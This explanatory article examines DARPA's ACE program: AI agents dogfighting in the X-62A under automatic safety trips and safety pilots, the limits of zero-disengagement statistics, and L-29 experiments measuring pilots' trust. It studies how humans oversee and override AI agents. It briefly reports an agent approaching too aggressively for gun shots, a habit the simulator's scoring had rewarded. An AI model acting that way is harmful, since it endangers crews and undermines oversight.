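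The aircraft can also disengage the agent by itself. Its designers proved a system of "safety trips" in the late 1990s, and The Air Current reports that the 2022 upgrade left its core unchanged. The trips monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the jet and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and one of the ACE safety pilots, found this "disconcerting" because the situation still appears to be getting worse for a moment. But he considered the protection so good that the team rated every flight test "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally.

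The limits also restrict how hard an agent can maneuver. In 2001 the simulation system could operate only between −2.44 and +6.8 g. If similar limits applied in 2023, the agents could not have repeated the long 9 g turns of the last simulated fight in 2020.

Thurling and Landers classed the simulation computers as not critical to the safety of flight, so engineers could reprogram them in less than an hour with little paperwork. Yet Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, describes ACE as the first use of machine learning in "flight-critical systems". Both descriptions are partly right, because the agent moved the controls of a fighter, but the crew's survival depended on the trips and the safety pilot. A battle manager alone in a single-seat jet would have no second pilot to watch the agent.

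A trip also ends whatever the aircraft was doing, which would be a serious drawback in a fight. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gentler system that they tested on the X-62A in September 2024. It was separate from ACE, and a human flew the aircraft, but the method would work for an agent too. The software mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees:

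command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The weight λ depends on a safety margin h. The software predicts what would happen if the aircraft began the backup turn immediately, and h is the smallest margin from any limit along the way. While h is positive, λ = e^(−βh), where the constant β sets how late the software intervenes. Far from any limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot notices nothing. When βh is 0.7, the two commands have about equal weight. When h reaches zero, λ is 1 and the backup turn has full control.

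Over five flights and 14 test points, the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. In one test the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the software kept the aircraft between them. The software limited g-forces by capping the command, at 4 g in one test. The measured force exceeded the cap by a fraction of a g because the aircraft takes a moment to respond. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes. This is a small number, but deliberately trying to break a limit tests a safety system much harder than a flight that never approaches it.

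### Why DARPA skipped the small drones, and what happened to the L-39s

DARPA had planned to fly its agents in small uncrewed aircraft before putting them in a full-size jet. It dropped that phase because the X-62A was ready and its safety system made the intermediate step less necessary. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), Ryan Hefron, the Air Force officer who had taken over as program manager, said that this saved a year or more. The program probably lost little technically by skipping the phase. Search doubts that results from small drones would carry over to fighters at all, since the two differ so much in speed and manoeuvrability.

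The program's plans for L-39 jet trainers were closer to its original purpose. *Calspan To Conduct AI-Automated Dogfighting Demo For DARPA* (Warwick) reported a four-year, $14.1 million contract to modify up to four of them. Janes reported that they would fly from Niagara Falls over Lake Ontario. *Pentagon plans AI dogfight competition with full-scale aircraft starting in late 2022* (Host) reported that DARPA had scheduled one-on-one fights for early 2023, two against one for that summer, and two against two for late 2024. The pilots would carry out battle-management tasks while their aircraft fought, and sensors would record their attention and stress. These flights alongside other aircraft would have tested whether a pilot can run a larger battle while software does the dogfighting.

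DARPA does not appear to have flown these team fights. According to its April 2024 announcement, all of the program's demonstrations of autonomous combat manoeuvres took place in the X-62A at Edwards in 2023. In Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024), also from April, Hefron said that a dogfight in which a human and an AI pilot work together was a milestone still to come. APL had set the developers two-against-one fights, but only in simulation.

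There is only one X-62A, so DARPA could not use it to fly two AI-piloted jets as a pair. But moving to the X-62A put DARPA's AI agents in a front-line type of fighter sooner, with better protection than a converted trainer would have offered.

### December 2022: real jet, simulated opponents

The first flights took place between 1 and 16 December 2022. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, counted 12, which ACE shared with the laboratory's own Autonomous Air Combat Operations program. The laboratory's agents practised beyond-visual-range combat and DARPA's practised dogfighting. Engineers could replace one program's software with the other's in minutes, and several times both programs completed tests within hours of each other.

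EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL supplied the dogfighting agents. In 2021, Shield AI had bought Heron Systems, the winner of the 2020 tournament. The X-62A flew real maneuvers against simulated opponents. A computer calculated the opponent's position, sent it to the agent, and scored shots from simulated weapons. Because the opponents were simulated, an agent that misjudged distance could lose the fight without causing a collision. The team varied the starting positions and opponents, and ran several tests on each flight.

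Hefron reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which DARPA did not specify. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by company engineer Chris Graham, describes one from the program's early flights. Pilots found that the agent closed in too aggressively for gun attacks. They suggested a rule of thumb that ties the speed of approach to the distance remaining, and the engineers added it to the agent's training. Graham reports that precision and safety improved immediately.

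The AlphaDogfight simulator had rewarded the same habit by scoring it as good shooting, although nobody has shown that Shield AI's flight agent inherited it from Heron's. A pilot in the cockpit recognised the approach as dangerous, and correcting the training required that pilot's judgement.

Search describes a group from the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that joined ACE in 2022 and had an agent flying within six months, whereas training in the program often took years. The agent used a liquid time-constant network, a type of neural network whose units change how quickly they respond as their input changes. But all teams had to use the same inputs, controls and task, and Search suggests that the long preparation for each flight discouraged them from exploring different algorithms.

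### New software almost every day

ACE made 21 test flights in three periods between December 2022 and September 2023. In that time, Kohler writes, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of almost 5,000 per flight. The Aviationist's *AI Agents in Action* (2024) reports that the team made more than 30,000 of those changes in a single four-week period.

According to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, engineers retrained the AI daily, updated the flight control laws overnight, and reprogrammed the aircraft to fly again the next morning. They could work even faster when they only needed to load a new version. James Valpiani, the commandant of the Test Pilot School, said that they had uploaded changes while the jet waited to take off and switched between versions of the same agent in the air between fights. He called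 this "a paradigm change" for aviation in Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024).

That is a fair description of the pace, since aviation authorities normally require long testing before they accept a change to software that controls an aircraft. The number of lines is less informative because it measures activity rather than progress. It also does not show how much the agents changed, since retraining a neural network can alter its behaviour throughout without anyone editing code.

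The rapid software changes greatly helped the team develop the agents, but they make it harder to generalise from the results, because a flight in December tested the software only as it stood that month. Valpiani also noted that neither civil nor military aviation had an established way to certify machine learning for flight-critical systems. Certification normally applies to a particular version of a system, and the team seldom flew the same version for long.

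### September 2023: fights against a crewed F-16

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16 in a series of fights over a couple of weeks. The team built up in stages, according to Maryann Karlen, the school's deputy commandant, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). The agent flew defensive set-ups first, then offensive ones, and finally "high-aspect" fights in which the two aircraft met nose to nose.

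In a defensive set-up, the opponent starts behind the agent, which has to avoid being shot. This was a sensible place to begin because the human in the pursuing aircraft can see what is happening and back off. In an offensive set-up, the agent does the chasing, so keeping a safe distance depends much more on the agent. In a head-on set-up, the aircraft approach each other at their combined speed, and either side can cause a collision.

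Karlen said that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. She almost certainly meant their closing speed, with each flying at around 600. The Washington Times (2024) gave 1,200 as the speed of the X-62A itself, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* gave Mach 2, which is faster still. Two aircraft closing at 1,200 miles per hour cover 2,000 feet in a little over a second, which leaves a safety pilot almost no time to notice that the agent is turning the wrong way and correct the jet's path. In the head-on passes, the crew therefore had to rely on limits that applied earlier, including the minimum distance and the set-up of the fight.

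According to Shield AI, two of those limits required the participants to stop the fight if an aircraft went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of the other. In the simulated tournament, agents could fly far lower and shoot from 500 feet. The winning tactic of 2020 would therefore have broken the 2023 rules, and an agent that depended on it would have had to learn to fight differently.

In its video about the tests, DARPA claims there were "no violations of the training rules." These rules are the Air Force's standing instructions for mock combat, and the Defense Department's summary describes them as partly ethical. The team tested whether agents avoided collisions, respected weapons engagement zones, which limit where a weapon may be used, and kept clear avenues of fire by not shooting when something else was in the way. Hefron told reporters that the first simulations had no rules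 against overloading the airframe and that developers added them before the agents flew.

A clean record of following the rules is valuable evidence because dogfight practice is dangerous for human pilots too. Valpiani cited dozens of mid-air collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over the past few decades. But the software around the agent contributed to the clean record, since it included its own protection against collisions and against exceeding flight limits. The published accounts do not show whether the agent always chose a safe path or whether other software sometimes kept it on one.

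Valpiani defined trust itself by these rules. He told reporters that "when we talk about trust in the ACE program", the subject was compliance with well-established norms while achieving the aims of the fight. Researchers would call this one part of trustworthiness, and it does not establish whether pilots would rely on the agent.

### The missing score

DARPA and the Air Force have not published a win-loss record for these fights. Hefron said that the agents "performed well", but declined to give the ratio for "national security reasons". He also argued that asking who won missed the point, because the tests were meant to establish that agents could fight safely. That is reasonable, but the program will eventually have to convince pilots that the agents are good at dogfighting if pilots are to hand that task over.

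The AI's 5–0 score comes from the simulated fights of August 2020, which used different rules and different versions of the software. Some web pages wrongly attribute it to the X-62A flights.

Other figures can also be mistaken for results. Shield AI required its agents, before they flew, to kill the opponent in more than 90 percent of offensive fights and to be killed in fewer than 10 percent of defensive ones. Brandon Tseng, the company's co-founder, told The War Zone that its fighter agent wins 99.9 percent of its fights, but did not explain where or against whom. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023, after a DARPA briefing on crewed versus uncrewed fighters, that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test".

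Kendall's qualification about structure matters because a fighter that starts behind its opponent ought to win most of the time, and Hefron and Valpiani said that some of the fights began with one aircraft already at a disadvantage. A win ratio would mean little without knowing the starting positions, the experience of the human pilots, and the information each side had. The agent received its opponent's position as data, while the human presumably had to keep the X-62A in sight.

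### What zero disengagements can prove

Kohler writes that the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the agent "during the dogfights". Hefron told reporters that pilots had not needed to take control away from the AI during the preparatory flights either. Neither statement covers how often the automatic safety trips disconnected the agent, which they could do without a pilot touching the switch.

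Suppose that all 21 flights passed without a disengagement, and that each had the same independent chance p of including one. The chance of 21 clean flights in a row is (1 − p)^21. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.13

If pilots needed to take over on 13 percent of flights, there would be a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no takeovers in 21 flights. The true rate may be far lower, but 21 flights are too few to show that.

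Even this figure is generous, because it uses every flight in the campaign. The December flights had only simulated opponents, so there was no other aircraft to hit. DARPA has not published how many of the 21 flights included a fight against the crewed F-16. Air & Space Forces Magazine places all 21 before the dogfights, though most other accounts include the dogfights in that total. If ten flights had involved a crewed opponent, for example, the upper limit for those flights would be 26 percent.

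The changes in software are a more basic problem, since the calculation assumes that the team tested the same thing each time. For a version that flew only once, a clean flight excludes almost nothing, because the upper limit is still 95 percent. On the other hand, one can argue that the last version was probably safer than the average because engineers were fixing faults as they went, and that each flight contained several fights. Both points are fair, but neither gives us a number, and fights on the same day with the same agent are also likely to go well or badly together.

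To show with the same confidence that an accident happens on no more than one flight in 1,000, a team would need about 3,000 flights without one, which is more than any experimental program could fly in a single aircraft. The evidence would have to come mainly from simulation, studies of near misses, and deliberately difficult tests. The differences that Hefron reported between simulation and flight limit how much can be learned from simulation.

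The number of times safety pilots switched the agent off also depends on their judgement. A nervous pilot might switch it off at the first odd turn, even if it would have recovered on its own. The ACE safety pilots were professionals who knew they had more than 200 automatic limits as a backup, which probably made it easier to wait. A count of zero could therefore reflect a very good agent, patient pilots or both.

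These flights still proved that agents trained largely in simulation could manoeuvre a real F-16 against a human opponent under strict rules, which was their main achievement.

### The Secretary of the Air Force goes along

Kendall flew in the front seat of the X-62A on 2 May 2024. An Associated Press reporter who watched the preparations and the flight described them in the Los Angeles Times' *An AI-powered fighter jet took the Air Force's leader for a historic ride* (2024). The flight lasted about an hour. The jet flew at more than 550 miles per hour and pulled 5 g as it and a crewed F-16 tried to force each other into vulnerable positions. The two jets came within 1,000 feet of each other, half the closest distance Karlen had given for September 2023.

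The Air Force published two accounts of how long the controls went untouched during Kendall's flight. In *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*, Hatch and Kozaitis write that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot behind him touched the controls "throughout the entire test flight". The U.S. Air Force's *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB* limits this to "several test runs against an adversary aircraft". The narrower version is safer to rely on because Shield AI writes that the AI took control "at the press of a button" once Kendall was in the cockpit, which suggests that a human was flying beforehand.

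Kendall climbed out of the cockpit grinning and said he had seen enough to trust the AI, which was still learning, to decide whether to launch weapons. He also said that humans would always oversee the use of weapons, and that not having the technology was a security risk for the United States.

Critics of autonomous weapons reject the first of these claims. The Associated Press contrasted it with a warning from the International Committee of the Red Cross about "ceding life-and-death decisions to sensors and software". Task & Purpose's *An AI-piloted F-16 flew the Air Force's top leader in a dogfight* quoted a joint appeal for international limits on such weapons, in which the heads of the Red Cross and the United Nations insisted that humans keep control of life-and-death decisions. They had issued the appeal the previous October, so it was not a response to Kendall's flight.

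The disagreement is partly about what oversight means. The previous December, Kendall had told a defence conference that "if a human being is in the loop, you will lose". He said people could supervise the AI but would lose if they tried to intervene, because the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act and the AI a microsecond. The agents that fought in 2020 were slower than that, adjusting the controls between 10 and 50 times a second, and an aircraft takes time to respond to any command. But an advantage of even a tenth of a second or two matters when a firing opportunity lasts a second.

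If Kendall was right about speed, human oversight of a dogfight has to happen mostly beforehand, when people decide which aircraft the agent may attack, where, and under what conditions. That is consistent with DARPA's idea of the battle manager, but it might not satisfy the Red Cross, because a person who approves a target in advance cannot take account of what changes during the fight.

The flight did little to test whether the agent could make weapons decisions. The missiles and guns were simulated, and the only other aircraft in the fight was known to be the opponent. The agent did not have to tell an enemy from an airliner, or recognise a pilot trying to surrender or escape. Kendall saw it manoeuvre well and concluded that he could trust it with weapons decisions, a different and more serious task. Banger, the pilot who lost to Heron's agent in 2020, had been more careful and trusted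 only the skills he had watched that agent use.

Kendall's willingness to get into the aircraft was still a sign of confidence. At 74 or 75 he was accepting 5 g and a close pass at high speed, and the officers who approved the flight were risking their service's civilian head. The Associated Press described the flight as partly intended to publicly show confidence, and it may well have influenced pilots and members of Congress, to whom he had announced it in advance. But APL had been running tests for the flight since April, a safety pilot sat behind him, and the trips were in place, so his confidence could have rested as much on those precautions as on the agent.

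To measure trust, researchers would need many pilots, agents of differing quality, and another task for the pilots to do. Kendall had promised senators that he and the pilot with him would "just be watching", and the safety pilots on the earlier flights had also been there to watch the agent. Pilots should watch the agent when testing an unproven aircraft, but DARPA wanted a battle manager to be looking at something else. It studied pilots in that role mainly in the University of Iowa's L-29 jet trainers.

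## Measuring pilots' trust in live flight

The University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory, which studies how people work with machines in aircraft and other vehicles, flies two L-29 Delfins, small two-seat jet trainers from Cold War Czechoslovakia. In the ACE trust experiments, a pilot sat in the back seat and did a task that stood in for battle management while the jet dogfought, apparently under an agent's control. Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat* dates test flights for the program to March 2021.

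Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) reported the main experiment in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*. They computed three possible signs of trust during each fight and compared them with the pilots' own ratings. They left for later work the question of whether the pilots trusted the agent too much, too little or about the right amount. Patrick Highland is an Air Force officer who earned his doctorate at Iowa, and Thomas Schnell directs the laboratory.

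### Why not just ask the pilot?

Earlier studies of trust in automation mostly asked people about it afterwards, typically with a questionnaire that had them rate statements such as "the system is dependable" from one to seven. Kintz, Banerjee and colleagues, in *Estimation of Subjectively Reported Trust, Mental Workload, and Situation Awareness*, describe such questionnaires as obtrusive and usually impractical during operations. In a dogfight they are nearly useless, because a pilot who is watching the fight while doing a separate task has no time to fill one in. Asking would also affect the measurement, because a pilot who had stopped thinking about the agent would start again when asked whether it was dependable.

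Asking after landing avoids the interruption but relies on memory. A pilot might be relaxed for the first 40 seconds of a fight, alarmed for the next ten as the agent dives towards the minimum altitude, and relaxed again once it pulls out and wins. A rating of five out of seven an hour later doesn't show when the pilot was alarmed or why. The pilot also knows by then how the fight ended, so the same dive may seem bold after a win and reckless after a loss.

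A cockpit could warn a complacent battle manager, or reassure a nervous one, only if it could detect the problem during the fight. SoarTech, the contractor responsible for the trust work, wanted a measure that pilots could also use outside the laboratory. Its senior scientist, Lauren Reinerman-Jones, told Halldale that an accurate and "fieldable" measure was essential for using autonomy "the right amount at the right time".

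### The instrumented L-29

The pilot in the back seat of the L-29 wears an F-35 helmet, which projects information in front of the eyes. According to Operator Performance Laboratory's *Two Instrumented Jet Aircraft* (2021), one tracker follows the pilot's head, and another follows both eyes and broadcasts the direction of gaze as it changes. The pilot faces a 21-inch touchscreen. Recorders capture the pilot's face, the view ahead from the front cockpit, and the helmet and touchscreen displays. The jet can reach 510 miles per hour and withstand 8 g with nothing under its wings, so it can subject a pilot to much of the physical strain of a real dogfight.

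Sensors on the body supply the rest. The laboratory has developed its own system for this since at least 2008, when *Neurophysiological workload assessment in flight* (2008) described versions that it had already used in aeroplanes, helicopters and cars. Those versions recorded brain activity, heartbeat, sweat, breathing and even differences in facial temperature. Operator Performance Laboratory's *CATS in a Nutshell* (2020) explains a later design, a wearable one, in which the amplifier and the computer are each about the size of a pack of cigarettes and fit in the pockets of a vest. One of the main requirements was that the equipment should not get in the way of someone bailing out. (Bailing out of the L-29 would mean climbing out, because the laboratory has disabled its ejection seats.)

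The system's most useful feature for studying trust is a shared clock. The system timestamps every reading, whether it comes from the pilot's heart, the helmet or the aircraft's navigation system, and sorts them all into one database. A jump in heart rate means little unless researchers can see what else was happening at the time. For example, it might come half a second after the agent rolls the jet upside down, just as the pilot's eyes leave the screen.

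### Who was flying the jet

Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations* describes an arrangement in which an AI generated the control inputs and a human safety pilot in the front cockpit carried them out. Psychologists call this a Wizard of Oz experiment, after the man behind the curtain. It allowed DARPA to start studying trust almost two years before its agents first flew a real fighter, without having to convince anyone that the software was safe to connect to the controls. In a later exercise publicised by Operator Performance Laboratory (2024), AI controlled both L-29s while the battle manager rode in a third jet.

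Having a person carry out the agent's commands changes what the evaluation pilot is judging. A safety pilot would refuse an order to fly into the ground and would probably soften many less extreme orders without thinking, so the evaluation pilot saw the agent's decisions after a competent human had removed the worst of them. The safety pilot also could not reproduce an agent's fine control. The agents in the 2020 tournament adjusted their controls far faster than anyone can follow an instruction, so the evaluation pilot would not have felt any twitchiness in the software. That twitchiness might be what would worry a pilot in a jet that an agent was really flying.

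It is less clear what the evaluation pilots knew about this. Aerospace Testing International writes that the flight was supposed to look to them "as if the AI is performing the aircraft maneuvers", and The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights* puts it in almost the same way. Neither article reports what the pilots were told in their preflight briefing. The researchers were open about the arrangement in print. The abstract of a related study, *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario* (2024), calls the friendly side "an agent-directed human pilot".

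The experimenters could have briefed the pilots in at least three ways, and the meaning of the measurements depends on which they chose. If they told the pilots that software was moving the controls, and the pilots believed it, the results are about trust in an AI that flies. If they explained that software chose the manoeuvres and a colleague flew them, the results are about trust in a human and a machine together. They might also have asked the pilots to act as though the AI were in control, in which case a pilot who never intervened may just have been following instructions.

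Test pilots would have been hard to fool for long, because anyone in the back seat of an L-29 knows there is a pilot in the front. The Air Force Test Pilot School supplied the evaluation pilots for Highland and colleagues, and its instructors and graduates had been using these aircraft for AI research since 2020, according to The Aviationist's *Two Highly Modified L-29 Jets Deploy to Edwards AFB* (2024). Some participants probably knew how the experiment worked, or had friends who did. The safest interpretation is that the results show how pilots behave when they are supposed to leave the flying to an AI, with a human they can rely on between them and the AI.

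### Nine pilots and nine vignettes

Highland and colleagues had nine evaluation pilots fly nine vignettes, short combat scenarios designed to resemble situations a pilot might meet in service. In each one, the pilot did a mission manager task while monitoring the agent that was, or appeared to be, fighting the dogfight. The researchers recorded where the pilots looked, how well they did the task, and their mental workload, which was calculated during the flight.

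Highland and colleagues concluded that objective signs of trust could be computed in real time during a live dogfight. They used three quantities, which they call "potential" indicators: whether the pilot disengaged the agent, how much the pilot cross-checked it, and the pilot's mental workload. They describe this as the first measurement of its kind in realistic live flight, and suggest that the same approach might work for other risky partnerships between people and machines, including automated trading.

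That conclusion concerns measurement and does not establish that the agent freed the pilots' attention, because the pilots had the agent in all nine vignettes. Measuring how much attention it freed would require the same pilots to attempt the same task while flying the aircraft themselves, and perhaps again with no dogfight. If a pilot scored 40 on the task while flying by hand, 70 with the agent and 90 with no dogfight, the agent would have recovered 30 of the 50 points lost by flying the dogfight by hand.

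### Disengagement

A pilot who switches the agent off has plainly stopped relying on it, at least for the moment. This makes disengagement the most direct of the three indicators, since it records a decision instead of a symptom. Dan Javorsek, then the program's manager, told Aerospace Testing International that "time per disengagement" was a major metric for ACE. Written out, it is

time per disengagement = time with the agent in control / number of disengagements

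An hour of agent-controlled flight with three disengagements gives an average of 20 minutes between disengagements. If there are none, the average is undefined, though it is probably longer than the time flown so far. Dogfights tend to last only minutes, so a pilot may fly a whole sortie without touching the switch, and the measure then cannot show whether trust rose or fell during the flight.

Javorsek compared the metric to the miles per disengagement that developers of self-driving cars record. People usually treat that number as a measure of the car. If a car goes 10,000 miles without its test driver taking over, the developer advertises this as evidence that the car is good. ACE proposed to use nearly the same number to measure the pilot's trust, but like the clean record in the X-62A, it depends on the agent as well as the pilot.

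### The cross-check ratio

Pilots who want to know what the agent is doing have to take their eyes off their own task. Javorsek explained that the researchers measured how much an evaluation pilot checked on the agent by looking out of the window, and compared this with the time spent on battle management. As a formula, his description comes to

cross-check ratio = time spent looking outside / time spent on the task

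In a two-minute fight, a pilot who looks outside for 24 seconds and works on the task for the other 96 has a ratio of 0.25. The idea is that a pilot who trusts the agent will look outside less. Unlike disengagement, this ratio produces data in almost every fight and can change from one moment to the next.

However, the ratio doesn't show how often the pilot looks or for how long each time. Those 24 seconds could be 24 one-second glances or three eight-second stares. If they are evenly spaced, the glances have gaps of about four seconds between them and the stares have gaps of 24. Both patterns give a ratio of 0.25, but only the short glances give the pilot much chance of catching a sudden mistake, while the stares leave longer unbroken stretches for thinking about the wider battle.

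A glance is just as hard to interpret. It may come from distrust, but air forces teach pilots from their first lessons to keep looking around, so a pilot who trusts the agent completely may still scan the sky for other aircraft out of habit. The participants were also test pilots watching a new technology dogfight, and they may have looked up out of curiosity. A pilot can also monitor the agent without looking up. A turn presses the body into the seat, and the sound of the air changes with speed, so someone reading a screen may know that the jet has just pulled hard to one side. These cues are one of the better arguments for doing such research in a real aircraft, but they also mean that eye tracking will miss some of the monitoring.

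The timing of the glances would be a better test than their total. A pilot who looks out of the window whenever the agent does something unusual, and otherwise stays on the task, is using attention well, but the ratio could be the same for a pilot whose glances are unrelated to the agent's behaviour. The laboratory's shared clock makes it possible in principle to compare the timing of glances with what the agent was doing.

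### Workload

The third indicator is mental workload, based on the idea that distrust is tiring. A pilot who trusts the agent can concentrate on one thing, but one who expects it to fail has to follow two and stay ready to take the controls. The laboratory's software estimates workload from bodily signals, with the heartbeat as a main source.

It also computes several measures of disorder in a pilot's behaviour, using the same quantity, entropy, that Lockheed's team used to keep its tournament agent exploring:

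H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of time the pilot spends in each state, such as facing in a particular direction. A pilot who faces the screen throughout has an entropy of zero. Dividing the time equally between the screen and the window gives an entropy of one bit, and dividing it equally among four directions gives two bits. *CATS in a Nutshell* presents the entropy of head movements as a measure of fatigue, situation awareness and focus of attention. These are different conditions, so a researcher who sees the entropy rise needs other evidence to tell which one has changed.

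The laboratory has found that another version, based on stick movements, is closely related to stress and overload. It works only while the pilot is flying, so once an agent takes over the stick, researchers lose one of their better measures of the pilot's state and have to rely more on heart and eye measurements.

Workload is probably the weakest of the three signs of trust because many other things affect it. The mission manager task may become harder, and g-forces make the heart work harder whatever the pilot thinks of the agent. A low reading could mean that the pilot is justifiably confident or has stopped paying attention.

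Thompson (2022) addressed part of this problem in *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, a master's thesis that Schnell supervised. Thompson set out to identify the phases of a dogfight in which a pilot's workload rises or falls while an autonomous pilot has control, and considered two groups of causes. The first is the geometry of the fight, including the distance between the aircraft and which has the better position. The second is conditions inside the cockpit, including how much the pilot has to do and what information the displays provide.

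If workload rises whenever the aircraft get close, researchers should compare a pilot's reading in a close pass only with readings from other close passes, or they will mistake the effect of the fight's geometry for distrust. If it rises because of a confusing display, engineers can redesign the display. DARPA's plan depends on pilots taking on additional tasks, which Thompson notes they can do only if their workload leaves room. A pilot might trust the agent fully and still have no capacity left in the hardest seconds of a fight, when the jet is pulling 7 g and the opponent is on its tail. In that case the pilot could manage the battle only intermittently, and the cockpit systems would need to delay less urgent decisions until the turn was over.

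### Checking the indicators against the pilots' own ratings

Highland and colleagues validated the three indicators against traditional subjective measures of trust. This is partly circular, since the indicators were developed because such measures are unreliable in combat. But a pilot's rating may be a reasonable guide to the fight as a whole, even though it is a poor guide to any one moment. If pilots who reported high trust had constantly switched the agent off, one of the measures would have been flawed. Kintz and colleagues likewise used people's reported trust as the target that their unobtrusive measures had to predict.

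But agreement among the four measures cannot show that the pilots were right to trust the agent. A complacent pilot with a bad agent would report high trust, rarely look up, have a low workload and never touch the switch, and so would a well-calibrated pilot with an excellent agent. To tell them apart, researchers need a separate measure of how well the agent performed.

### Three pilots with the same disengagement rate

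If each of the nine pilots flew all nine vignettes, the experiment produced 81 fights. An invented example with the same number of fights shows what a disengagement rate leaves out. Suppose three pilots each supervise an agent through 81 fights, and an expert panel later reviews every fight and decides whether the agent flew safely. Pilots A and B have the same agent, which is unsafe in 9 of each pilot's fights. Pilot C has a different agent, which is unsafe in 27.

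| Invented data | Pilot A | Pilot B | Pilot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent unsafe, pilot disengages | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Agent unsafe, pilot leaves it on | 1 | 8 | 18 |
| Agent safe, pilot disengages | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Agent safe, pilot leaves it on | 71 | 64 | 54 |
| Total disengagements | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Disengagement rate | 11% | 11% | 11% |

Pilot A is well calibrated, taking over in 8 of the 9 dangerous fights and interfering in only 1 of the 72 safe ones.

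Pilot B disengages just as often but at the wrong times. B takes over in 1 of the 9 dangerous fights and 8 of the 72 safe ones, or 11 percent of each. B would have done as well by ignoring the agent and taking over one fight in nine at random. B's trust is too high when the agent is dangerous and too low when it is safe, so an average of B's trust could look healthy. Counting B's correct choices is also misleading, because B chose correctly in 65 of the 81 fights, or 80 percent, but 64 of those were safe fights in which B did nothing.

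Pilot C is dangerously over-trusting and would be the hardest to catch. All nine of C's disengagements were justified, so an investigator who reviewed only those fights would find a flawless record, better than A's. C's mistake was leaving the agent on in 18 dangerous fights. Nobody would examine those unless they also reviewed fights in which nothing appeared to happen.

The needless disengagements also matter, though they are less alarming. SoarTech told Halldale that letting the agent keep control when it is better at the task is just as important as taking over when it goes wrong. Each time B interrupts a safe agent, B stops managing the battle and goes back to flying a jet, perhaps from a bad position and without having followed the fight.

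Such a table is hard to fill in with real data because the agent's fight ends when a pilot disengages it, and nobody sees whether it would have recovered. To find out, reviewers would have to restart the fight in a simulator from the moment of the takeover and let the agent continue. They would also have to decide what counts as unsafe, because passing 400 feet from another aircraft breaks a training rule, but a pilot might reasonably accept it in a war.

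Because a safety pilot flies the manoeuvres in the L-29 experiments, the researchers could decide in advance which fights would contain a mistake, script a mistake that looks alarming but is harmless, and have the safety pilot fly it the same way for every participant. They would then know whether the agent made a mistake in each fight and would need to measure only the participants' trust.

In the related study of agent appropriateness, six students from the Test Pilot School watched the friendly agent fight opponents of low, medium and high difficulty, and rated how appropriate its behaviour was. The ratings changed with the difficulty of the opponent, which suggests that pilots do not form one fixed opinion of an agent. This is encouraging, because an agent may well be safe against a weak opponent and unsafe against a strong one. However, the ratings reflect only the pilots' views. A tougher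 opponent could have made the agent fly worse, or it could have made the same flying look worse because the fight was going badly.

SoarTech had planned from the start to compare trust with the agent's performance, but had still not taken that step by November 2021. Nearly a year later, Highland and colleagues still left sorting trust into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust to future work. DARPA then held a "Trust Capstone" at the Test Pilot School in January 2023, using simulators to study how well pilots and agents matched, and planned trust-calibration flights in the X-62A for later that year. The delay is understandable, since the agents were changing so quickly that any estimate of their trustworthiness would soon have been out of date. But DARPA was therefore putting agents into a real fighter before it had published a way to distinguish justified confidence from complacency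 in pilots.

### How far nine test pilots can stand for the rest

Eighty-one fights would be a respectable sample if they were independent, but fights by the same pilot resemble each other. Some people check everything, and others rarely look up. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent observations as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of fights, m is the number per pilot, and ρ measures how alike one pilot's fights are, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical behaviour. With 81 fights, nine per pilot and a moderate ρ of 0.3, the result is about 24. If each pilot always behaved the same way, it would be nine.

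Comparisons between pilots also have a sample size of nine. If researchers tested whether pilots who report more trust also look outside less, the correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.67 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Researchers could easily miss a real but moderate relationship, and one that did reach significance would probably look stronger than it is.

The participants were also unusual because they were test pilots, who evaluate unfamiliar aircraft for a living. They might watch an agent more closely than a squadron pilot would, because their job is to find faults, or they might wait longer before intervening, because they are used to machines that behave oddly and want to see what happens. These tendencies would push the indicators in opposite directions, so there is no simple correction. DARPA's plan would eventually put young pilots on their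 first operational tour in the cockpit, and they might react quite differently. The Test Pilot School also paid for the research, and Schnell's laboratory was testing its own instruments. Neither is improper at this stage, but a study by an independent group, using other equipment and ordinary squadron pilots, would add a lot to the evidence.

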